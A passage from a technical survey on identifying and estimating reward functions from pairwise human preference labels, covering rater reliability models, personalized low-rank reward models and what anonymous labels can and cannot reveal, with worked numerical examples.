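Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, make the condition explicit for one step of their estimation method, which solves for the rewards with the reliabilities held fixed. The equations weight each comparison by the square of its rater's reliability. Once the rewards are centred, the solution is unique if the graph defined by these weights is connected. Comparisons from a rater with zero reliability have zero weight, so they cannot help to connect the graph.

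When a rater's reliability β is known, each label carries β² times the usual information, p(1 − p). For an evenly matched pair, 16 labels from a rater with β = 0.25 are as informative as one label from a rater with β = 1. If one rater supplies 100 labels that bridge two groups of items, the standard error of the estimated difference between the groups is about 0.2 when β = 1 and about 2 when β = 0.1. An analyst who calculates λ₂ or effective resistance for such a dataset should therefore count each label as β² labels.

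### Crowd-BT: raters who reverse their choices

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, model unreliability in another way. In their model, Crowd-BT, a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability η and reverses the resulting choice otherwise. If d is the reward difference, the rater chooses the first item with probability

P = η × σ(d) + (1 − η) × σ(−d).

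A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary model, one with η = 0.5 guesses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every choice. The following table compares a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.9 and a rater with reliability β = 0.776. The two have the same choice probabilities when the reward difference is 1.

| Reward difference | β = 0.776 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.805 |
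| 5 | 0.980 | 0.895 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.900 |

The first rater confuses similar items but almost never gets an obvious pair wrong, while the second gets about one obvious pair in ten wrong, as might happen through inattention or misclicks. Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT departs from the idea of noisy perception behind the Bradley–Terry model and is hard to extend to rankings of three or more items.

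The difference in form also affects identification. Multiplying the rewards and adjusting η does not preserve the Crowd-BT probabilities, so a single rater's judgements of three items can reveal η. Let k = 2η − 1. Rearranging the formula for P gives

2P − 1 = k × tanh(d/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Let a, b and c be the values of 2P − 1 for A over B, B over C and A over C. The reward difference between A and C is the sum of the other two, and the addition formula for tanh is

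tanh(u + v) = (tanh u + tanh v) / (1 + tanh u × tanh v).

Substituting a/k, b/k and c/k for the three hyperbolic tangents gives c = (a + b)/(1 + ab/k²), and solving for k² gives

**k² = abc / (a + b − c).**

Suppose η = 0.9 and the gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 1. Then a and b are 0.3697 and c is 0.6093. The formula gives k² = 0.0833/0.1301 = 0.64, so k is 0.8 and η is 0.9. The other root, k = −0.8, corresponds to η = 0.1 with all rewards reversed. Once we know k, we can calculate the size of each gap, so the scale is identified too.

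This result depends entirely on the shape of the logistic function. For a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model with any positive reliability β, the log-odds for A over C are the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C, and the formula returns k = 1. Crowd-BT attributes any shortfall from that sum to reversals, but a different link function can cause the same shortfall. For example, if a rater never reverses a choice but follows the Cauchy link, and chooses A over B and B over C with probability 0.731 each, then the probability of choosing A over C is 0.837 and the formula gives η = 0.88. The analyst would wrongly conclude that this rater reverses 12% of choices. With the cumulative normal link, the formula gives η = 1.04, which is impossible for a probability.

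The estimate of η is also imprecise. With η = 0.9, unit gaps and 1,000 labels on each of the three pairs, its standard error is about 0.06, and few raters supply 3,000 labels in total.

Comparing raters with one another is safer. If two raters judge the same pair, tanh(d/2) is the same for both, so the ratio of their 2P − 1 values equals the ratio of their k values. This would also hold if another symmetric function replaced tanh. We can therefore tell from shared pairs which raters are more reliable, and only the overall level of reliability depends on the exact form of the model.

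#### The reversed ranking in practice

Crowd-BT has its own version of sign reversal, in which every η becomes 1 − η and every reward changes sign. Chen and colleagues encountered it in a simulation with 100 items and 100 raters. They measured accuracy as the share of item pairs that the fitted rewards ordered correctly.

| Average η of the raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, every η starts at 1 | Crowd-BT, η starts from five known pairs |
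|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |

In the last row, most raters were wrong more often than right. An algorithm that initially treated every rater as reliable found an almost perfectly reversed ranking, and flipping it would give an accuracy of 0.891. Estimating each rater's initial η from five pairs with known answers was enough to prevent this. These pairs added very little information about the rewards beyond their sign, which the other labels could not determine.

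### Which raters must judge the same pairs?

So far we have assumed that we know each rater's choice probability for a pair. In most datasets, a rater sees a pair once, and the pair may never appear again. Evidence about a rater then comes largely from how often they agree with others.

*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation for tasks with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Rater i has a skill q(i) between −1 and 1 and answers each task correctly with probability (1 + q(i))/2. When raters i and j judge the same tasks, their expected rate of agreement minus their expected rate of disagreement is q(i) × q(j), whatever the correct answers are.

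Suppose three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their skills are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.48 for the first two raters, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the last two. Without knowing any correct answer, we can recover the first rater's skill, because

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 = 0.8².

Suppose four raters are arranged in a square and each shares tasks only with the two neighbouring raters. If their skills, in order around the square, are 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, the product of any two neighbours' skills is 0.48. The same is true if their skills are 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, so even unlimited tasks could not show which two raters are better.

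The general condition concerns a graph in which each node is a rater and edges join raters who judge the same tasks. Ma and colleagues prove that the skills are identified only if every component contains a cycle of odd length. If a component has no odd cycle, we can split its raters into two groups so that no two raters in the same group share tasks. Multiplying the skills in one group by a number and dividing those in the other by the same number then preserves the product of skills for every pair of raters who share tasks. Odd cycles determine the sizes of the skills but not their signs, which require a further assumption, such as that the skills in each component have a positive sum.

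The counterpart to algebraic connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix we get by changing the minus signs in this graph's Laplacian to plus signs. It is zero exactly when some component has no odd cycle. The bound that Ma and colleagues prove for the error in the skills grows as this eigenvalue shrinks. Their bound also requires all skills to be clearly above zero, so they suggest removing raters who appear to guess. An odd cycle that passes through a guessing rater is useless, because two of its products are zero.

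This result applies to preferences if we treat each pair of items as a task whose correct answer is the better item. It assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every pair, which is crude because people make more mistakes when two items are similar. Under Crowd-BT, the expected product is k(i) × k(j) multiplied by the average of tanh²(d/2) over the shared pairs. A triangle of raters then determines their values of k up to a common factor, provided that the item pairs shared by any two of them are, on average, as difficult as those shared by any other two.

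If every pair has only one label, this graph has no edges. The analyst then has to use items that recur in several pairs, or features that items share, to put the raters on a common scale.

### How much does modelling reliability help?

The benefit depends on how much the raters differ and how many labels each provides. Jin and colleagues simulated nine raters comparing 20 items and measured the results with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

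| Reliabilities | Share of labels kept | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | One β per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters at 10, six at 0.25 | 80% | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| Three raters at 10, six at 0.25 | 20% | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| All nine at 2.5 | 80% | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| All nine at 2.5 | 20% | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |

When the data came from three careful raters and six who were nearly guessing, both reliability models did much better than Bradley–Terry, though Jin and colleagues had generated it with one β per rater. When all nine raters were equally reliable, estimating nine unnecessary parameters made the results slightly worse, mainly when there were few labels.

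BoRaEM, the method that Shejole and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates one β per rater on much larger datasets. The logistic likelihood is awkward to maximize over rewards and reliabilities together, so BoRaEM introduces an auxiliary random variable for each label (a Pólya–Gamma variable) that makes the log-likelihood quadratic in the log-odds. It then repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the expected value of each auxiliary variable, κ, from the current estimates.
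2. Hold the rewards fixed and set each rater's reliability to Σd / (2Σκd²), where d is the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Raters who usually choose the item with the higher estimated reward get a positive reliability.
3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve a system of linear equations for the rewards.
4. Centre the rewards, rescale them to a standard size, and adjust the reliabilities to compensate.

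Steps 2 and 3 alternate several times in each round. The last step removes the shift and the scale by convention. All reliabilities start at 0.8, and a prior pulls the reliabilities of raters with few labels towards zero.

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on FaceAge, a dataset in which crowdworkers judged which of two faces was older. They added artificial spammers who chose at random, always picked the same side, or gave deliberately wrong answers, and tried a mixture of the three. As the spammers' share of the raters rose from zero to 44.4%, BoRaEM and the two models of Jin and colleagues were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model's accuracy dropped substantially.

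Without added spammers, BoRaEM barely improved on Bradley–Terry. Kendall's tau rose from 0.5754 to 0.5795, and the share of item pairs ordered correctly rose from 79.01% to 79.21%. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed test questions with large age gaps. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the improvement was larger, from 0.341 to 0.370, but Crowd-BT reached 0.378. Perhaps errors on that task were closer to occasional reversals than to noisy perception, though one dataset is weak evidence.

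In simulations without malicious raters, Bradley–Terry also beat BoRaEM when labels were sparse. Modelling reliability seems most useful when some raters guess or mislead, and less useful after screening has removed them.

The theoretical guarantee for BoRaEM covers less than these experiments do. It requires a number of labels at least proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. FaceAge has about 37 million rater-item pairs and 250,249 comparisons. The proof also assumes that no rater's comparisons form a cycle and that all rewards lie within 0.1 of zero, which keeps every choice probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Even under these conditions, the guarantee bounds the error in solving each round's optimization problem, not the distance between the estimated and true rewards.

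### What if reliability also varies from pair to pair?

All these models assign each rater one reliability that applies to every pair. Xing argues that attention varies with the comparison. Raters may be split because two answers are almost equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small reward difference.

In Xing's model, published in July 2026, each pair has its own attention multiplier β(i, j), and the log-odds are β(i, j) × (r(i) − r(j)), plus a default term for influences such as the order of presentation. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults:

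| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds | Probability of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| A–C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| B–C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 |

Although the majority is right about every pair, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of labels gives A, B and C rewards of about 0.27, 0.33 and 0, which ranks B above A. This happens because B's advantage over C is easier to notice than A's larger advantage over C.

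The log-odds in this example are inconsistent because they add up to 0.6 going from A to B to C, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 0.1. Xing tested for such inconsistencies in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Inconsistent cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single reward per model was correct (p = 0.008). The best single set of rewards still lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The result doesn't show that attention caused the inconsistencies, because the votes came from many people and prompts.

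Estimating the multipliers along with the rewards would not solve the problem. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own multiplier, every reward function that ranks the majority's choice higher in each compared pair fits the data. The fit is perfect when β(i, j) equals the observed log-odds divided by the proposed reward difference. In the table above, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0. If the default terms are also free, any reward function fits, including one that reverses the ranking.

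Comparing more pairs cannot identify the sizes of the reward differences, because each new pair adds one equation and one new multiplier, so there are still more unknowns than equations. Adding more raters to the same pairs doesn't help either if a hidden error is equally hard for everyone to notice. We can identify each rater's reliability relative to the others, but for each pair we can identify only the product of its reward difference and its multiplier. To separate the two, the analyst must restrict how attention varies or measure it in some other way.

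## What if raters have different rewards and each label names its rater?

Raters can disagree because they want different things. For example, one may like short answers and another long ones. Each rater k then has their own reward function r(k, i) and chooses i over j with probability σ(r(k, i) − r(k, j)). Because each label names its rater, we could learn this probability from unlimited data for every combination of rater and pair that appears in the dataset.

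### Each rater needs a connected graph

If one rater's rewards give no information about another's, we have a separate problem for each of the M raters, and the proof for a single shared reward applies to each. A rater's rewards are identified, up to a constant, if and only if the pairs that rater judged connect all the items. This takes at least K − 1 cells per rater, or M(K − 1) in total.

The running example has three cells but would need 3 × 3 = 9. Rater 1 judged only A and B, so we know that this rater's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, but nothing about the rewards for C or D. Rewards of 1, 0, −1, −2 for A, B, C and D fit rater 1's choices as well as 1, 0, 5, −8 do. With a shared reward, the three cells implied that anyone would choose A over D with probability 0.953, but with separate rewards we can't tell from them which of the two any rater prefers.

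Real datasets can fall much further short. Without any shared structure, each rater in MultiPref would have to judge every pair for us to identify all of that rater's reward differences, but the average rater judged less than 2% of the pairs.

### Can we average rewards across raters?

Even if every rater's graph is connected, each rater's rewards have their own zero and their own unit, and the unit depends on how noisy that rater's choices are. If rater k has an underlying reward u(k, i) and a reliability β(k), the choice probabilities depend only on β(k) × (u(k, i) − u(k, j)), so we can recover this product but not β(k) or the reward difference separately. A careless rater with strong preferences can give the same data as a careful rater with mild preferences.

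This doesn't matter if we only want to predict one rater's choices or train a language model for that rater. It matters a great deal when we combine raters. Suppose rater 1 chooses A over B with probability 0.881 and rater 2 chooses B over A with probability 0.731:

| Assumption about scale | A minus B, rater 1 | A minus B, rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters are equally reliable | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
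| Rater 2 is a quarter as reliable as rater 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Each rater's best and worst items are 1 apart | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The average reward is higher for A in the first row, higher for B in the second, and equal in the third. The raters' choices are the same in all three rows, so the analyst has to pick the scale on other grounds.

The constants cause less trouble. They cancel when we compare two items' average rewards over the same raters, but not when the two averages are over different raters. They also affect any rule that chooses the item whose lowest reward across raters is highest. Suppose rater 1's rewards for A and B are 2 and 0, and rater 2's are 0 and 1. If we add 3 to both of rater 1's rewards, the lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule chooses B. If we instead add 3 to both of rater 2's rewards, the lowest is 2 for A and 0 for B, so the rule chooses A.

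### Shared base rewards

People's tastes usually have something in common, and a model can use this to work with fewer cells. Suppose all raters share q base rewards, and each rater's reward is a weighted sum of these with personal weights. If we centre each rater's rewards to sum to zero and put them in a matrix with a row per rater and a column per item, the matrix has rank q.

To count the unknowns, start with q weights for each of the M raters and K − 1 free values for each of the q base rewards, which makes q(M + K − 1). Some of these are redundant. As Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, point out, we can mix the base rewards with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights. For example, weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity give the same rewards as weights of 1.5 on "accuracy plus brevity" and 0.5 on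 "accuracy minus brevity". A q × q matrix has q² entries, so the number of unknowns that affect the rewards is

q(M + K − 1) − q² = **q(M + K − 1 − q).**

Identifying the rewards requires at least this many cells. When q = 1, the count is M + K − 2, the same as for a shared reward with differing reliability, because each rater's single weight is their reliability.

| Base rewards, q | 3 raters, 4 items | 1,000 raters, 100 items |
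|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,098 |
| 2 | 8 | 2,194 |
| 5 | – | 5,470 |
| 10 | – | 10,890 |
| No shared structure | 9 | 99,000 |

With 1,000 raters and five base rewards, the minimum is about 5.5 cells per rater, compared with 99 if the raters have nothing in common. Adding raters divides the cells needed for the base rewards among more raters, but the minimum per rater never drops below q, because each new rater adds q new weights.

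The mixing also limits how we can interpret base rewards. The data determine the rewards that the weights and base rewards produce together, so a base reward that looks like "brevity" may be one of many that fit the data equally well.

### Why the count is not sufficient

The cells also have to be in the right places. A rater with fewer than q cells has undetermined weights, however many cells the other raters have. If one group of raters judges only medical answers and another judges only code, each group's base rewards can be mixed separately, so the labels don't determine how the medical weights correspond to the code weights.

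Even well-placed cells can leave more than one answer. Suppose four raters each compare item E with three of the items A, B, C and D. Rater 1 skips A, rater 2 skips B, rater 3 skips C and rater 4 skips D. We set E's reward to zero for every rater, which leaves the rank unchanged. That gives 12 cells, which is exactly the minimum for q = 2, since 2 × (4 + 5 − 1 − 2) = 12. These rewards fit:

| Rater | A | B | C | D | E |
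|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 *or* 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 *or* 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 *or* −1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 *or* −1 | 0 |

If we take the first number in each skipped cell, rater 3's rewards are the sum of rater 1's and rater 2's, and rater 4's are rater 1's minus rater 2's. If we take the second number in each, rater 3's rewards are four times rater 2's minus rater 1's, and rater 4's are rater 1's minus twice rater 2's. Both matrices have rank 2 and match all 12 cells, and no other rank-2 matrix matches them all. Rater 3 chooses C over E with probability 0.731 in the first matrix and 0.269 in the second.

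The Jacobian test from the previous section would not detect the second solution, because it covers only nearby values and this solution is not nearby. Separate solutions were impossible with q = 1 because we could rearrange the equations into linear ones, but with two or more base rewards, products of unknowns remain. In this example, one more cell, such as rater 1's choice between A and E, would show which solution is correct.

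### Estimation results and their conditions

Real data consist of noisy labels in scattered cells, and the analyst seldom knows q. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, fit the whole matrix of rewards by minimizing the usual logistic loss plus a penalty on its nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and penalizing it pushes the matrix towards a low rank without fixing the rank in advance. They prove that for a matrix of rank q, the mean squared error per rater and item is, with high probability, at most a constant times

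q × d × log d / n,

where n is the number of labels and d is the average of the number of raters and the number of items. The error has an additional term if the matrix is only approximately of rank q. In simulations with 100 to 250 raters, as many items and q = 4, the error curves for different sizes lined up closely when plotted against n/(q × d × log d), as the theorem predicts.

The theorem assumes that each label's rater and pair are drawn at random, that each rater's rewards sum to zero, and that no reward exceeds a known bound. The bound rules out matrices whose information is concentrated in a few entries. In an example from Lu and Negahban, every reward is zero except that one rater likes one item and dislikes another. This matrix has rank 1, but with 1,000 raters and 100 items, only 197 of the 4,950,000 combinations of rater and pair would show a preference. Ten thousand random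 labels would probably miss all of them.

Even when the average error is small, the errors for particular raters can be large. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) bounds the largest error in the matrix. It assumes that each rater's reward is a smooth function of a few unknown features of the items, that each rater judges a random set of pairs, and that no rater judges far fewer pairs than the rest. The method applies the nuclear-norm penalty to the matrix of choice probabilities and then converts the probabilities into rewards.

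If the number of raters is roughly the square of the number of items, the number of labels needed from each rater depends on the approximate rank of the probability matrix and on logarithmic factors. Fitting each rater separately would require at least a number of labels per rater proportional to the number of items. The condition on the number of raters is demanding, since 100 items would require something like 10,000 raters. Fan and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for one rater's reward difference and for the average difference across raters. The intervals for individual raters require splitting the sample and knowing the rank. The averages are of log-odds, so interpreting them as average underlying rewards requires the equal-reliability assumption in the first row of the earlier table.

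#### Ideal points

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies a different kind of shared structure. Each item has d known features, each rater has an ideal point in the space of features, and raters prefer items closer to their ideal point. All raters use the same distance metric, but the analyst doesn't know its weights on individual features and pairs of features. The metric has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each ideal point has d.

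Although distances involve products of these unknowns, a change of variables makes every reward difference linear in them, so the analyst can check identification by computing the rank of a matrix. Canal and colleagues prove that, when the reward differences are known exactly, identification requires:

- at least d comparisons from every rater;
- at least D + dM comparisons in total;
- at least D + d + 1 items.

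With 10 features, one rater alone would have to judge at least 65 pairs, while 55 raters would each have to judge at least 11. These minimums are enough for some sets of pairs but not all. When raters give single noisy labels on random pairs and the link function is known, the error in the metric and the average error in the ideal points provably shrink as labels accumulate.

In a test on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours, a shared metric predicted choices slightly better than separate metrics when each person had judged fewer than 20 pairs. With more pairs, separate metrics did better. The shared metric may have been only approximately right, but close enough to help when data were scarce.

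### Reward models with personal weights

Several recent reward models for language models learn shared base rewards from many raters' named labels. They then keep the base rewards fixed for a new rater, who has to supply only enough labels to fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proposed such models at about the same time as Shenfeld and colleagues.

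| Study | New raters | Labels from each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 643 PRISM participants | about 4 | 71.0% of choices correct; 61.0% with one reward for everyone |
| Bose and colleagues | 20 raters of Reddit summaries | 50 | 66.7%; 64.3% with one reward |
| Bose and colleagues | 1,000 simulated raters | 9 | 93.3%; 86.4% with one reward |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | Personalized answers beat GPT-4o's 67% of the time |
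| Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated raters | 10 | about 70% of choices correct |

These results concern prediction, which can be accurate even when the weights aren't identified. The model that Bose and colleagues trained on PRISM uses 4,096 features of each response. With d features in place of separate items, the number of unknowns becomes q(M + d − q), so even a single base reward would leave 643 + 4,096 − 1 = 4,738 unknowns. The 643 raters in the training set supplied only about 2,470 labels. Many different base rewards must therefore fit the training data, and the accuracy depends partly on the pretrained features and on which solution training reaches.

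The simulated raters also made the task easier. In the version shown in the table, nearly all of them followed one of ten existing reward models. Identifying which of the ten a rater followed from nine labels is much easier than estimating ten separate weights.

Bose and colleagues also require each rater's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. This assumes that all the raters share a common scale. If one rater had the same tastes as another but twice the noise, that rater's rewards would be half as large, and such weights could represent both raters only if some base rewards were flat or canceled each other out.

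#### Overlap between raters

Shenfeld and colleagues say that most available datasets lack labels from several raters on the same pair, which makes the learning problem ill-posed. To see why, suppose the dataset has P pairs from different prompts, and each pair's reward differences are unrelated to those of other pairs. There are then q(M + P − q) unknowns. If only one rater judges each pair, there are P cells, which is too few with two or more raters, even for q = 1. Each pair needs at least q raters, and each rater needs at least q pairs.

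PRISM has no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated annotations until each prompt had 50. Bose and colleagues used the original data and relied on features to link the prompts. MultiPref has overlap, with four labels per pair. Without features to link the pairs, four labels would be too few to identify more than three base rewards, even if each label revealed an exact choice probability.

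Features learned without raters' names may miss what people disagree about. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on pooled labels and then refitted its final layer for each new rater. The refitted model did no better than the original, but refitting worked when the features had been learned from named labels. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response and always chose the response with the higher reward, so adapting to real raters would probably take more labels.

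#### Making the most of a few labels

A system needs fewer labels from a new rater if it chooses its questions well. Shenfeld and colleagues ask about the pair whose label is least certain under the current weights. In their experiments, 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They also found little benefit from using more than about six base rewards when each rater gave 40 labels.

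Other models need to learn less from the new rater's labels. *FaST* (2025) fixes the feature rewards in advance and learns only their weights, which also removes the mixing problem. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses earlier raters to learn starting weights that can be adapted to a new rater with a few labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a probability distribution over a new rater's weights, which seems appropriate when a few labels leave them very uncertain.

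*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what raters' rewards share from how they differ. Mixing the base rewards doesn't change the average of the raters' rewards or each rater's difference from that average, so a split into these two parts can be well defined, though it would still depend on the scale of each rater's rewards.

### Why more raters do not reveal any one rater's reward

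A dataset can grow by adding labels from the same raters or by adding new raters. New raters help to determine the base rewards, but each also adds new weights to estimate, and only that rater's labels give direct information about those weights. Statisticians call such unknowns incidental parameters, a term from a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott.

Suppose each rater judges each of two pairs once. In the first pair, both answers are accurate and one is longer. In the second, only the longer answer is accurate. Rater k assigns a reward of θ(k), which may be negative, to the extra length, and every rater assigns a reward of 1 to accuracy. Rater k picks the longer answer with probability σ(θ(k)) in the first pair and σ(θ(k) + 1) in the second.

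Two labels give very little information about θ(k). The maximum-likelihood estimate is infinity if the rater picks the longer answer both times and minus infinity if the rater never picks it, no matter how many other raters there are.

The value of accuracy, however, can be recovered. Consider only the raters who picked the longer answer exactly once. The odds that they picked it in the second pair and not the first are

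σ(θ + 1)(1 − σ(θ)) / [σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ + 1))] = e^(θ + 1) / e^θ = e.

The taste for length cancels, so 73.1% of these raters picked the longer answer in the second pair whatever the mix of tastes, and the log-odds give the correct value of 1. The analyst needs the raters' names to know which two labels came from the same person.

Maximum likelihood overestimates the value of accuracy when all the unknowns are estimated together. For any proposed value δ of accuracy, the best-fitting θ for a rater who picked the longer answer once is −δ/2. Substituting this into the likelihood gives σ(δ/2) = 0.731, so the estimate of δ approaches 2, twice the true value, as the number of raters grows. Reward models that fit personal weights and base rewards together could have a similar bias when each rater gives few labels.

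A prior keeps the personal estimates finite by pulling them towards the average rater. Suppose a weight has a standard deviation of 1 across raters, its feature differences have a typical size of 1, and the choices are close to even. Treating the errors as approximately normal gives:

| Labels from the rater | Standard error without a prior | Influence of the rater's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 50% |
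| 15 | 0.52 | 79% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 93% |

When a rater has given four labels, half of the estimate of their reward comes from other raters. The estimate may predict the rater's choices reasonably well, but it is weak evidence of how that rater differs from the others.

Averages over the population are easier to estimate. Suppose 10,000 raters each judge a random 1% of the pairs among 100 items, so about 100 raters judge each pair. If their choices are close to even, Fan and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 for the average reward difference, even though no rater judged the pair more than once.

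For such averages, many raters with few labels each are better than a few raters with many. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a fixed reward model's average loss on the training labels and its average loss over the population. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, even with one label each. With a fixed set of raters, the bound levels off above zero however many labels they give, because those raters may not be typical of the population. Suppose the variance of the loss is 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them. One label from each of 1,000 raters gives a standard error of 0.007. A hundred labels from each of ten raters gives 0.032, and further labels from the same ten would barely reduce it.

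For a fixed budget, the bound is therefore smallest when each rater gives one label. But such a dataset cannot be used to learn personal weights, because no two labels come from the same rater.

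## What if raters have different rewards and the labels are anonymous?

Suppose raters choose A over B with probability 0.6, and nobody recorded who gave which label. Every rater's reward may be 0.405 higher for A than for B. Or the raters may be split, with 80% putting A ahead by 1.09 and 20% putting B ahead by 5. The split population also chooses A with probability 0.8 × 0.748 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.6, but its average reward difference is 0.8 × 1.09 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.13, which favours B. Anonymous labels on this pair can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected.

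### Why the average reward is not identified

If d is a rater's reward for A minus their reward for B, anonymous labels reveal the average of σ(d) across raters, but not the average of d. The logistic function σ is nearly flat at the extremes, so the labels barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. Replacing 1% of the raters with people whose reward for B is 100 higher than for A would lower the average of d by about 1, but would change the probability of choosing A by at most 0.01.

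*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that the ranking of items by average reward cannot be recovered from anonymous labels, whatever continuous link function the raters follow. The problem can arise with just two items and two types of rater, where raters of the same type have the same rewards. The paper's target is the average because only weighted sums of the raters' rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits their choices. As with named raters, averaging assumes that all the rewards are on a common scale.

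Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that any algorithm's estimate of the raters' mean reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with perfect data and only two raters. For example, if the pooled probability of preferring one option to another is 0.6, one rater's probability could be almost 1 and the other's just over 0.2. The closer the first gets to 1, the larger the difference in reward between the two options, averaged over the raters.

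With two equally weighted raters, the majority still orders the options correctly by average reward, because σ(d₁) + σ(d₂) is greater than 1 exactly when d₁ + d₂ is greater than 0. This can fail when the groups differ in size, as in the split population.

In the running example, the analyst now sees only a pooled probability of 0.731 for each of the three pairs. The labels on A and B could come from several people who disagree, so the analyst can no longer infer that rater 1's reward for A is 1 higher than for B.

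### What does a single fitted reward rank by?

Engineers usually fit one reward function to anonymous labels anyway. With unlimited data, the fitted function ranks items by their Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers the item to a randomly drawn alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* attributes this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023).

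An equation that Procaccia and colleagues derive shows why. If λ is the strength of the penalty on large rewards, the fitted reward of each item i satisfies

actual win rate of i = λ × r(i) + predicted win rate of i.

The right-hand side increases with r(i), so an item that wins more often gets a higher reward. This argument requires every item to face the same mix of opponents. In a sparse comparison graph, an item may win often because its opponents are weak, so the fitted rewards may not rank items in the same order as their raw win rates.

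The Borda count depends on which alternatives the dataset contains, even when the data are unlimited. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, half the raters give A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so B is best on average. Suppose we draw both items in each comparison from the same mix, with A and B equally common:

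| Share of C in the mix | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | B |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | A |
| 33% | 0.524 | 0.507 | A |

B beats A with probability 0.502. A beats C with probability 0.575, while B beats C with probability 0.520, so adding more of C to the mix helps A relative to B. The ranking also depends on the raters' noise. If every rater were half as reliable, B would come first even when C made up a third of the mix.

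Adding near-copies of C would have the same effect as drawing C more often. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give less weight to items that closely resemble others in the dataset. The weighting made the fitted rewards less sensitive to duplicates in their case study, which used language models as raters, but it does not identify the average reward.

A pooled reward can also favour an item that few people like best. Suppose a third of raters give short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another third give them 4, 1 and 0, and the remaining third give them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But if we sample all three equally, medium summaries have the highest Borda count, at 0.502 against 0.499 for the others.

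The same paper analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to find out how often the mix of alternatives matters. It estimated a reward for each answer in each group of respondents, then varied how often each answer appeared in simulated comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The paper calculated these comparisons from a model of the survey answers because respondents did not make pairwise choices.

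### When can anonymous labels identify the types?

If there are only a few types of rater, comparisons of many items can reveal them. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider two types, in unknown proportions, that each follow the Bradley–Terry model. With K items, each type has K − 1 free rewards, and the share of raters in the first type is one more unknown. Each pair of items gives one equation.

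| Items | Pairs | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
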